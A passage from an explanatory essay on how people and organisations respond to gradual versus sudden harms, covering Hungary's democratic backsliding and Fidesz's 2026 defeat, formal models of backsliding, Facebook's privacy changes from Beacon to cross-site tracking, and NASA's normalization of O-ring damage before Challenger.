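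Pressure from abroad also worked at times, but it sometimes came too late. In 2019 the government shelved a plan for separate administrative courts after European institutions criticized it. Earlier, the government had lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change in November 2012, but by then the government had already filled many of their posts.

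Voters also objected at the polls. In 2014 and 2018, more than half of voters chose parties other than Fidesz, yet Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats both times. These voters had noticed the government's conduct, or at least disliked it for some reason. Their disapproval failed as a safeguard because they split their votes among several parties, and the election law put a divided opposition at a disadvantage.

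A moving baseline might better explain 2022, when Fidesz won 54% of the vote after twelve years in power, but there were more immediate reasons for that victory. Before the election, Orbán gave pensioners an extra month's payment, exempted people under 25 from income tax and froze some food and fuel prices. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and he presented himself as the candidate of peace. The opposition's leader got five minutes on public television to present his programme. Voters who rarely hear criticism of the government may think it is normal even if they remember how things used to be.

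### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 a new party, Tisza, won 53% of the vote to Fidesz's 38%, according to the nearly complete count in OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026). Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Fidesz until 2024. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, and turnout was a record 79.6%, according to bne IntelliNews's *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

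| Election | Fidesz's share of the vote | Fidesz's share of the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | 38% | 26% |

Orbán had designed the election rules to give the first-place party a large bonus in seats, assuming that party would always be Fidesz. Tisza turned 53% of the vote into 71% of the seats by winning in the countryside, where districts had fewer voters and Fidesz had been strongest. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, reports that Magyar sometimes held rallies in six or eight villages a day. Four years earlier, she had written that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. He still controlled them in 2026, but Fidesz had lost too many votes for the rules to keep it in power.

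Polls suggest that corruption mattered more to voters than the legal changes did. Daily News Hungary's *Why Orbán lost* reports a Medián survey in which people most often blamed corruption for Fidesz's defeat. The outlet also reports a poll in which six in ten respondents called corruption the government's most serious failure and about half pointed to healthcare. It lists concern about the rule of law further down, after education and the economy. The pollsters asked why Fidesz had lost, not why respondents had voted as they did. Corruption flourishes when courts and journalists are weak, so voters may have objected to a result of backsliding without objecting to the steps that led to it.

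Corruption was not new in 2026, so something else must explain the timing. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, argues that many voters had knowingly tolerated it while their living standards rose. Then inflation climbed and growth stalled. The European Union's suspension of funds, which began in late 2022 over corruption and violations of the rule of law, added to the slowdown and left Orbán with less money for his allies. Social Europe puts more weight on Magyar, since Fidesz had survived stagnation and scandals before but had never faced a credible challenger from its own ranks.

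The campaign also showed people how many others wanted change. Scheppele describes rallies that grew as this became clear, much as Kuran's theory of hidden preferences would predict. More than 2,500 local groups, known as Tisza Islands, then gave people a way to act together, according to *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán* (2026). CANVAS's *From Backsliding to Breakthrough* (2026) argues that the groundwork began before Magyar appeared, so his arrival may have been more an opportunity for change than its cause.

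Public disapproval removed Hungary's government peacefully, while votes still counted, but it took sixteen years. An ordinary majority might not have been enough to repair the damage, because Fidesz had written many rules into laws that could only be changed by two-thirds of parliament, or 133 seats. Tisza won 141. If it had won only a simple majority, Magyar would have governed under Orbán's constitution, with Orbán's appointees in place.

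The victory also gave one party the same unchecked power that Orbán had used. In his first hundred days, Magyar forced out Orbán loyalists, including the country's president, according to Heitzer's *Ungarn* (2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the same period, asks whether Tisza will reform the election rules that reward the largest party. Tisza would have to give up an advantage it now has.

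### A model in which a leader gains by stopping early

*Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a leader can gain support by attacking democratic rules, even though most citizens dislike the attack. The leader frightens people with an attack and then stops short of what they feared. Most accounts of backsliding assume instead that the leader loses some support and hopes to survive the loss.

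A leader in the model first decides whether to challenge democratic rules, perhaps by defying a court. If he does, citizens form an expectation of how far he will go. He then chooses how much damage to do, from a mild amount up to a maximum of 1. A citizen's direct benefit or loss is

u = θ(1 + d) − d,

where d is the damage and θ measures how much she wants the leader's policies. Someone who doesn't care about the policies either way has a θ of 0, so for her u is simply −d. Her support also depends on whether events turn out better or worse than she expected:

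support = u + η(u − reference point).

The reference point is the u she expected after the challenge, and η is the weight she gives to relief or disappointment.

Suppose such a citizen expects damage of either 0.2 or 1.0, with equal probability. Her reference point is the average of −0.2 and −1.0, or −0.6. If the leader stops at 0.2 and η is 1, the outcome is 0.4 better than she expected. Her support is then −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, which is higher than the 0 she would have given a leader who never attacked.

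| What the leader does | u | Reference point | Her support | Share of all citizens who support him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Attacks and stops at 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 60% |
| Attacks and goes all the way | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 27% |

The last column applies the same beliefs to a whole population whose values of θ are spread evenly from −1.25 to 1.25. Citizens back the leader if their support is at least 0. The partial attack gains the leader support from people who mildly dislike his policies and are relieved that things weren't worse.

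Attacking is still a poor strategy for leaders on average. In the example, support after an attack averages −0.6, because the disappointment when one leader goes all the way cancels the relief when another stops. The leader who stops benefits only because citizens think he might have gone all the way, and they must think this likely enough. With η at 1, the citizen in the example supports the leader after a partial attack only if she thought the chance of the worst outcome was above one in four.

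The model assumes that citizens don't know the leader's real aims. They form expectations after the challenge but before they learn how far he will go, and those expectations are correct on average. They judge him only at the end. The beliefs in the example are illustrative, whereas Grillo and Prato derive them from what leaders of different kinds would do. The example's mild attack is also slightly milder than their main version allows when η is 1, though they report that relaxing this limit strengthens the result.

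A citizen in this model compares the present with a future she feared, not with the recent past. She still remembers what democracy was like before the attack, so reminding her of it might do little good. She needs to realize that the leader created the danger he seems to have spared her from.

Grillo and Prato illustrate the pattern with Boris Johnson, who suspended the British parliament for five weeks in August 2019. More people opposed the suspension than supported it, and his net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled against him, he accepted the decision, and by the end of October his rating had reached +2%. The recovery may also reflect the new Brexit agreement he negotiated that October, which many of his supporters had been waiting for. The case is also weak evidence that he planned to retreat, because the court forced him to.

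In Poland, the governing party let a near-total ban on abortion advance through parliament in 2016. More than 100,000 people protested, and parliament rejected the bill three days later. Support for the party had fallen from about 40% to 35% and then recovered to 38%, so the party lost little from the episode but didn't gain from it. Hungary fits the model even less well, because Orbán seldom retreated from changes that strengthened his hold on power.

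### A governor who breaks the rules in stages

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested two strategies for weakening democracy on 4,234 Americans in January 2024. One was to take the worst actions first and then ease off, which would work if people judge a leader by the relief they feel afterward. If people instead compare each step with the last, a leader would do better with the second strategy, starting small.

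Participants read about an imaginary governor of their own state who shared their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. He also belonged to their party, if they had one. He then took six actions, three months apart. In one group, the actions became steadily more harmful to democracy. The first stopped election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the last was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. A second group saw the same actions in reverse order, and a third saw them in an irregular order. A fourth group read about a governor who did controversial things that broke no democratic rules, such as vetoing a bill. After every action, participants said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election.

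The order of the actions changed how soon people voted to remove the governor, but not how many eventually did. After the first action, 30% of the rising group and 52% of the falling group had voted to remove him. After the second, the figures were 46% and about 68%. By the end, 81% to 82% of each of the three groups had voted to remove him at least once.

Over the whole experiment, people who had not yet voted to remove the governor were 32% more likely to do so at any given action in the falling group than in the rising group. Irregular order protected the governor about as well as rising severity, with a difference of only about 4%, small enough to be due to chance. Yeung had instead predicted that rising severity would protect the governor best.

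The high removal rates need some caution, because 60% of people also voted at least once to remove the governor who was merely controversial. Participants had six chances to vote, and one vote for removal was enough to be counted. Breaking democratic rules therefore raised the share who ever voted to remove the governor by about 21 percentage points, from 60% to 81%, which is a large effect but much smaller than 81 points.

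One of Yeung's explanations is that people add up the offences and act once the total is high enough. In a made-up example, the six actions have harm scores from 1 to 6, and a person removes the governor once the total reaches 10. In rising order, the running total is 1, 3, 6 and then 10, so she acts after the fourth action. In falling order, it is 6 and then 11, so she acts after the second. The total is 21 after all six actions in any order, so anyone with a limit of 21 or less eventually removes him. The example reproduces both the early gap and its disappearance.

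It explains the irregular order less well. In that order, the total runs 4, 7, 12, so the same person would act after the third action, sooner than in rising order. The experiment found at most a slight difference in that direction. An erratic governor may be harder to read, or the actions may have been too similar for their order to matter much. In an earlier survey, people had rated the mildest action at 50 and the worst at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100.

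The results count against the strategy of doing the worst first, but they don't refute Grillo and Prato's model. Citizens in the model can't remove the leader between his attack and his retreat, whereas more than half of the people in Yeung's experiment who saw the worst action first voted to remove the governor immediately. The governor also never retreated. His later actions were milder, but each was a new offence, so people had little reason to feel relieved. Of those who had kept him after the worst action, 33% voted to remove him after the second-worst. A leader who can't be removed before the next election might still benefit from citizens' relief if he really does stop.

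Yeung's experiment is closer to politics than the laboratory tests of pace with penny jars and coloured dots, and its results favour the view that people respond to total harm. But participants saw all six actions within minutes, without interruption and described in neutral language. They didn't have to remember the first offence for a year and a half while pro-government newspapers explained it away. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they know the whole record, which Hungarian voters often didn't.

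### Voters who notice and put their party first

Voters may also keep a leader whose undemocratic actions they see and dislike because they still prefer him to the alternative. Graham and Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom had undemocratic positions. Yeung quotes their conclusion that "only a small fraction of Americans prioritize democratic principles" when they vote, and that the fraction shrinks as people become more partisan.

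*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents Milan Svolik's model of this choice. Each voter has an ideal policy and loses the square of the distance between it and the policy she gets. Informed voters also lose the square of the amount by which a leader manipulates the election. Suppose policies run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The leader offers 0.5 and manipulates the election by 0.8, and an honest challenger offers −0.5.

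A voter in the centre, at 0, loses 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 with the leader and only 0.25 with the challenger, so she votes against the leader. A voter at 1 minds the cheating just as much and also loses 0.89 with the leader, but she votes for him because she would lose 2.25 with the challenger. In this example, everyone to the right of 0.32 votes for the leader. The more voters there are at the extremes, the more cheating a leader can get away with, whether he does it slowly or all at once.

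Polarization has a more mixed effect in Grillo and Prato's model. If it widens the range of θ in the earlier example to between −2.5 and 2.5, a partial attack raises the leader's support to 55% instead of 60%, and a full one cuts it to 38% instead of 27%. Because leaders gain less from a partial attack and lose less from a full one, polarization should lead to fewer partial attacks and more full ones.

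Yeung's participants seem far more willing to punish their own side than Graham and Svolik's. The main reason may be that they gave up little by voting to remove the governor. Nobody told them who would replace him, so they didn't have to imagine a governor from the other party, as they would in a real election. Dislike of the other party also made surprisingly little difference in the recall experiment. A one-standard-deviation increase in dislike raised the chance that someone would never remove the governor by only two to five percentage points.

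Hungary's last two elections look very much like a test of this idea. In 2022 six opposition parties, from the left to the formerly far-right Jobbik, ran together against Orbán. They got about a million fewer votes than the same parties had won separately in 2018, because most former Jobbik voters switched to Fidesz. In Scheppele's reading, conservatives would not vote to restore democracy if doing so might bring back the left. Four years later they could remove Orbán without that risk by voting for Magyar, who is centre-right. Fidesz lost more than 200,000 rural voters, according to Átlátszó (2026), and Tisza won about half a million more rural voters than the joint opposition had in 2022.

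The economy had also worsened between the two elections, so the new challenger was not the only reason for the result. But if party preference was a large part of the problem, showing people a fixed baseline would not have been enough. They already disliked some of what they saw and were waiting for an acceptable alternative.

Slow backsliding can succeed even when voters remember the past and fully understand what is happening. In a model by Luo and Przeworski, which Grillo and colleagues also review, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. When a leader is popular, they don't expect to want a replacement soon, so they lose little from each small increase in his power. He keeps adding to his advantage, and if voters later change their minds, they may no longer be able to remove him.

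### Whether people want more democracy as they lose it

A more hopeful theory is that public opinion works like a thermostat. In this view, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien developed in the 1990s from American attitudes to government spending, people want less of something as they get more of it, and more as they get less. In its simplest form,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more. If people want democracy at a level of 8 and have 7, their demand is 1. If the level falls to 4, their demand rises to 4. It doesn't matter whether the level fell in a year or in thirty, so long as P* stays where it was. If P* sinks along with P, the thermostat has a moving baseline and stops working.

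*In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2020) used surveys from 135 countries over as many as 30 years and found that public support for democracy tended to rise after democracy declined and to fall after it advanced. People reacted mainly to changes in the parts of democracy that restrain majorities, such as courts and minority rights, and not to changes in elections. If this is right, small declines in democracy should provoke opposition as they add up.

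The evidence for a thermostatic effect is weaker than it first appeared. Few countries run the same survey every year, so researchers must estimate support for democracy from scattered and differently worded questions. When Tai, Hu and Solt repeated the analysis and allowed for the uncertainty in those estimates, they no longer found support for the effect. Valentim's work on "staged democrats" also suggests that people may tell an interviewer they want democracy without voting for it.

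Hungarian election results don't fit the thermostat pattern well either. Fidesz's vote share rose from 45% in 2014 to 49% in 2018 and 54% in 2022, while the rules became steadily less fair. Its share fell only after living standards suffered and a conservative challenger appeared. Demand for democracy may have grown over those years without showing up in the results, because Hungarians were also voting on pensions, the war in Ukraine and whether they found the opposition acceptable.

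## Facebook and online privacy: sudden and gradual versions of similar changes

Facebook's users may have been in a similar position to the many Hungarians who disliked their government for years before a challenger they could accept came along. In 2006 and 2007, the company suddenly changed how it used people's information, and users protested within days. Over the next seven years, it built a much larger system for recording what people do on other websites, and no protest stopped it. The two cases are unusually easy to compare because they involve the same company and many of the same users, although they differed in more than pace.

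### The News Feed and Beacon

In September 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which collected members' activity on the site, such as adding a friend or ending a relationship, and showed it to their friends. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Lessons From the Facebook Riots* (2006) that friends could already see these changes, but they had to visit the member's page to find them.

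More than 745,000 people joined a protest group in about three days, according to Time. Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, puts Facebook's users that year at 12 million, so roughly one in sixteen had joined. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized and added privacy controls, but the News Feed stayed. According to InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem*, users could now stop the site from announcing a change in their relationship status, for example, but friends who visited their page would still see it. Joining the group had taken less than a minute. Few people boycotted the site, and it gained members every day.

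One critic told Georgetown University's student newspaper, The Hoya (2006), that Facebook had moved "way too quickly" and that people would have welcomed a slow introduction. This is one person's guess, but it is the same as the slow-change hypothesis.

In November 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, which reported what people did on other websites. When someone rented a film on a participating site, a small box let them decline by clicking "No, Thanks". In Facebook's *Announcement* (2007), Zuckerberg admitted that if people forgot to decline, Beacon still shared their activity with friends. *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* (Boulton, 2007) reports that Facebook began to ask for explicit approval after more than 50,000 people signed a petition. About a week later, Facebook let users turn Beacon off, and it eventually shut the program down.

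The largest protest group against Beacon that Fortune (2007) mentions had 68,000 members, out of 57 million Facebook users. That is about one-fiftieth of the share of users who joined the group against the News Feed, yet Beacon's opponents achieved more. It helped that the retailer Overstock pulled out, Coca-Cola held back, and users sued. Facebook was also shown to have made a false claim. An executive told *The New York Times* that Facebook received no information about purchases people declined to share. Within hours, the security researcher Stefan Berteau showed that it did, and that it also received data about people who had logged out or had never had an account. Beacon was also of little use to the people it exposed, unlike the News Feed.

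### How tracking returned

In April 2010 Facebook offered other websites a Like button. When a page with the button loads, Facebook's code on the page makes the visitor's browser request the button from Facebook. That request includes the page's address and can also carry a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. Facebook's cookies contained users' account numbers, so Facebook could learn that a named person had read an article about bankruptcy, for example, even if that person never clicked the button.

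Beacon had used much the same technique, but more visibly. People who used a Beacon site saw a notification box, and their friends saw the purchase. Visitors to sites with the new system saw only a small thumbs-up icon.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | More than 50,000 sites install Facebook's new buttons within a week | Journalists ask about tracking, and Facebook says it doesn't use the data for advertising |
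| November 2010 to May 2011 | A Dutch researcher and then *The Wall Street Journal* show that the buttons report visits even without a click | Facebook denies tracking users, and blames a "bug" for its tracking of people without accounts |
| September 2011 | An Australian security contractor shows that tracking continues after users log out | Facebook promises to remove account numbers from its cookies after logout |
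| December 2012 | Facebook proposes to end users' right to vote on privacy changes | 88% of voters object, but too few vote for the result to bind Facebook |
| June 2014 | Facebook announces that it will use people's browsing on other sites to target advertisements | Searches for ways to block advertisements jump that autumn, but the policy stays |
| September 2014 | Facebook ties the tracking to users' real identities, across their devices | Facebook keeps the system |

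Facebook had given users the vote in 2009, after the Beacon affair. It required a turnout of 30%, which by 2012 meant more than 300 million people. About 589,000 voted, and many users complained that Facebook hadn't told them about the election.

The earlier objections had some effect, since Facebook changed its cookies and repeated its assurances. But its code stayed on the websites and spread to millions more. When Facebook decided to use the data for advertising, it needed only a software update and new terms. Facebook's capacity to track people grew gradually, but it announced the most important use of that capacity on a single day. The theory that people fail to notice small steps doesn't easily explain why that announcement provoked so little effective opposition.

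### The disappearance of Facebook's rivals

Srinivasan argues that users no longer had an alternative to Facebook in 2014, so it could do what they had refused in 2007. Social networks were free, so they had to compete on quality, including privacy. Facebook's 2004 policy promised not to use cookies to collect private information. When Facebook launched Beacon in 2007, MySpace still had twice as many users, and an angry Facebook user could switch. By June 2014, most rivals had faded, and Google was about to close its own network, Orkut. Someone who left Facebook then would lose touch with most of the friends they had there.

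On this account, users' standards never fell. In a 2010 poll, 67% of Americans said advertisers should not be able to target people based on their browsing. In 2014, 91% felt they had lost control over how companies collect and use their personal data. By 2018 Facebook scored lower for customer satisfaction than almost every American airline, but it kept gaining users. Users may have been dissatisfied for reasons other than privacy, but these figures don't suggest that the public had come to see tracking as normal.

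Srinivasan's legal argument is more controversial. Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019), written by an early Facebook user who never took the company's statements as promises, doubts that Facebook broke antitrust law. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* calls her history "selective, although not inaccurate". In November 2025 a US judge rejected the government's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, holds a monopoly in social networking, partly because people also spend so much time on TikTok and YouTube. That ruling was about Meta's power in 2025, so it doesn't settle what choices users had in 2014.

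The News Feed is harder to explain with Srinivasan's argument. Kokalitcheva (2016) recalls in *Facebook's News Feed Rocked the News Headlines 10 Years Ago* that Facebook was then only America's second-largest social network. Users therefore had an alternative, but they stayed. Fear of losing them may still have restrained the company. The dates also fit the argument only loosely, because MySpace had stopped growing by 2008, six years before Facebook began to use the tracking data for advertising.

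Visibility may have mattered as much as competition. Beacon could reveal a Christmas present to the person it was for, while the later system revealed people's browsing only to Facebook. If Facebook had introduced invisible tracking overnight in 2007, perhaps few people would have protested either. One company's history isn't enough to separate the effects of pace, competition and visibility, because all three changed between Beacon and 2014.

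### Did people get used to less privacy?

Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan think people have gradually grown used to online surveillance. *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (Schneier on Security, 2024) applies shifting baseline syndrome to this change. Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, which suggested that it was monitoring its customers. Some people objected to calling this spying, because everyone expects a cloud company to monitor its service. Schneier and Raghavan see that expectation as the problem. Even security experts treat whatever was common at the start of their careers as normal. Since the US Supreme Court protects privacy where people have a "reasonable expectation" of it, lower expectations can also weaken the legal right.

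The essay proposes that regulators work out what a healthy system would look like, as fisheries scientists do when they calculate a sustainable catch, instead of comparing each decade with the last. This would replace a moving baseline with a fixed one. A sustainable catch can be measured in tonnes, but the essay suggests no equivalent measure for privacy. The comparison also fits Facebook poorly. The 2014 tracking announcement came only eight years after the News Feed, so most adult users could remember what Facebook was like before.

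The dispute over Microsoft's Recall, from the month the essay appeared on Schneier's blog, shows how hard it is to judge whether people have stopped minding. Microsoft had just announced the feature, which would regularly save pictures of whatever was on a user's screen. One reader commented that his colleagues in the US defence community had gone from shock to acceptance "within a day or two". Two days after that comment, Microsoft responded to critics by making Recall optional, and it then postponed the launch.

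Experiments give some support to the idea that people judge privacy by what they had before. *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti, 2018) tested whether people respond to the absolute level of protection or to a change in it. In the design the researchers describe on the LSE business blog, participants answered two surveys. In the first survey, one group got strong protection, while a second group learned that the researchers would link their answers to their email addresses and share them with outsiders. In the second survey, everyone got the same medium protection, which was a loss for the first group and an improvement for the second.

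The change in privacy protection affected how much people actually disclosed more than people expected when they only imagined the choice. The absolute level of protection mattered less than they expected. A company could therefore make people more willing to share by offering poor privacy and then improving it a little.

However, Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020), in *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making*, repeated the work with German students and found that the level and the change affected what people said they would do, but not what they actually disclosed. The researchers suggest that privacy-conscious students may have held back in the real task, which would hide an effect. The original effect may also be weak or depend on who takes part.

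In *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein describe an experiment with real money. Shoppers received either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link purchases to their names, and could then swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. People seem to value privacy more when they already have it, which suggests that their baseline for privacy can shift. However, some shoppers may have kept their card just because they were given it.

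Acquisti and colleagues also describe households in Helsinki that agreed to live with monitoring equipment. At first the residents changed how they talked and dressed at home, but they got used to the sensors. Once people had accidentally walked naked past one, they worried less about doing it again.

Facebook users made less of their information public while the site's default settings were making more of it public. In 2005 more than 80% of profiles in the Carnegie Mellon University network publicly showed the owner's birthday, and by 2011 fewer than 20% did. Almost everyone in that network kept the default privacy settings in 2005, but only about 7% of users did in a 2017 study cited by Agenda Digitale. The samples differ, but neither suggests that people lost interest in privacy. They hid the information they could see and control, mostly from strangers. Over the same years, many showed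 more to their friends, and therefore more to Facebook.

### Resignation and Apple's question

People may also dislike data collection but think that resisting it is useless. Draper and Turow (2019) call this "digital resignation" in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They consider it a rational response and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

The opt-out that Facebook offered in 2014 sent users to an advertising industry website, where they had to repeat the process for every browser and device. Srinivasan estimates that a family of three would need to do it about nine times. The site often reported an error, and people who later deleted their cookies had to start again. Opting out stopped only the targeted advertisements, and Facebook still collected the data. Anyone who had tried this could reasonably conclude that opting out was pointless.

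*Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) extends the idea of resignation from individuals to institutions, which can also come to accept data collection as inevitable. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) argues instead, based on an online field experiment, that people disclose information because they can't tell how risky it is, rather than because they don't care. Resigned people, by contrast, know what they want but can't get it.

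Giving people an easy and effective way to refuse tracking should separate those who accept it from those who are resigned to it. Apple offered roughly that in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. People could refuse with one tap.

Most iPhone users refused tracking when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission. The analytics firm Flurry estimated that only about 4% of American users allowed it in the first weeks. Firms that counted only people who had seen the question reported that around 40% agreed, which is still a minority. iPhones had offered a setting to limit tracking for years, but most owners had never used it. Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

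Because of Apple's question, users didn't have to notice the tracking themselves, find out what others thought or organize a protest. Each refusal took effect whatever other users chose, and nobody had to leave Facebook. The refusals fit both resignation and Srinivasan's argument, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that people no longer minded. But refusing had no downside that users could see, so it may reflect only mild dislike. The word "track" in the question probably also encouraged people to say no. And the decision to ask came from Apple, which had its own advertising business and enough power over the iPhone to make Facebook comply.

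### Scandals with a name

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had used data from about 87 million Facebook users to target voters. Most of them had never taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but a friend had. *The Guardian* had reported the core of the story in December 2015, to little effect. By 2018 there was also a whistleblower and a link to Donald Trump's election. People now had a culprit and a consequence to object to, and could see millions of others objecting in the same week.

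Zuckerberg had to testify before Congress, and in 2019 US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion, about 7% of its revenue that year. In a Pew survey a few months after the story broke, about a quarter of American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, but Facebook's worldwide membership kept growing. The company had largely stopped apps from collecting data about users' friends in 2015, so much of the anger concerned a practice that was already over, while Facebook's tracking on other websites continued.

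A more recent discovery led to a faster correction. In June 2025, researchers in Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium revealed that Meta's code on websites was passing information to the Facebook and Instagram apps on Android phones. This let Meta connect people's browsing to their accounts even if they had deleted their cookies or used a private window. Meta stopped the day the researchers published, after about nine months in which hardly any user could have known about it. Google, which makes Android, said the method violated its rules. That December, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements. It had announced this change in advance, and this time it kept the change in place.

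## Safety rules that loosen inside organizations: the space shuttle and AI companies

Facebook's users seldom saw what the company did with their data. Engineers inside an organization are better placed to object, because they see a problem first-hand and often have a duty to report it. But NASA kept launching the space shuttle for more than four years while engineers were finding damaged seals in its booster rockets. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its seven astronauts.

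The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because no disaster has followed. Her 1996 book on the Challenger accident popularized the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Some researchers now apply it to AI companies, which have published safety rules since 2023 and rewritten them several times.

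### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. The design therefore set a clear, fixed baseline of no damage to the rings.

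| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opens when it should close | NASA engineers call the design unacceptable, but Thiokol doubts that it matters, and the design stays |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas erodes a primary ring by 53 thousandths of an inch | Nobody reports it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | NASA managers accept that the backup ring may not work | NASA reclassifies the joint as having no reliable backup, then waives its rule requiring one a week before the April 1983 launch |
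| February 1984 | Two primary rings erode on one flight | NASA accepts "some O-ring erosion" on future flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot passes primary rings and heat reaches a backup | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but" acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never seals, and its backup erodes | NASA imposes a formal launch constraint in July, then waives it for six flights in a row |
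| January 1986 | The problem remains unsolved | NASA's tracking system lists it as closed five days before Challenger's launch, which managers later call an error |

By 1984 the erosion limit for the rings had moved from zero to 90 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not go deeper, and a ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA treated the difference as a safety margin, though it was about 5%. The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 lost 171 thousandths, nearly twice the supposed maximum.

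Managers said the leak test had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and they raised it. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, later suggested that the failed prediction should also have made them doubt the same analysis for the joints between cases. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied that the new test guaranteed a working primary seal.

The stronger test probably made damage more common. Putty in the joints was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings, but air from the test blew holes in it. As NASA raised the pressure in two stages, the share of flights with erosion or escaping gas in the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

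NASA paid attention mainly to anomalies outside the range of earlier flights. Its moving baseline was therefore the worst damage a shuttle had survived, which was especially dangerous because, unlike an average of recent years, it could not fall when conditions improved. Each new record widened the range of damage that seemed normal.

The drift was mainly in how much damage NASA tolerated. The damage itself didn't grow as steadily, and the deepest erosion engineers ever found in a joint between cases on a recovered booster came on the shuttle's second flight.

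NASA also read too much into its 24 safe flights. If a flaw destroyed one flight in 25 on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette.

Some engineers objected throughout. NASA engineers warned of "catastrophic failure" in a January 1978 memo, and the commission found no reply to their second memo, sent a year later. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that a failed seal could cost lives. In October a colleague began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" But senior NASA officials heard weaker warnings. In February 1985, for example, managers cut an 18-page analysis of the seals to a one-page chart for the top-level review and left out the effect of cold.

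### Proving that a launch was unsafe

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26 °F (−3 °C) at launch time the next morning. The O-rings had never flown below 53 °F, so Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. On a conference call, NASA official George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and another engineer kept arguing for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol approved the launch.

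Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, because most damaged seals had held. Under the usual rule, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to delay the launch.

They had better evidence than they realized. When the managers discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged seals, which included both warm and cold launches. They left out the undamaged flights, all of which were warm. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above and on all four flights at 63 °F or below.

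If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21),

or about one in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before the launch.

### Columbia, and a dispute about blame

Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. Engineers got mixed signals, since a flight with less damage often followed a bad one and convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Other damage occurred so often that engineers began to see it as proof that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget and schedule left little money or time to investigate problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

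Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the way an organization divides up its work hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. Senior NASA officials relied on information from the project teams whose judgements they were supposed to check.

The pattern returned 17 years later with Columbia. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on many flights without destroying one. In January 2003, a piece hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reports that the shuttle's budget and workforce had both shrunk by more than 40% in a decade. NASA had also accepted a description of the shuttle as "mature and reliable", which made individual anomalies seem to need less attention. The board describes a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated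 foam strikes without enough engineering evidence.

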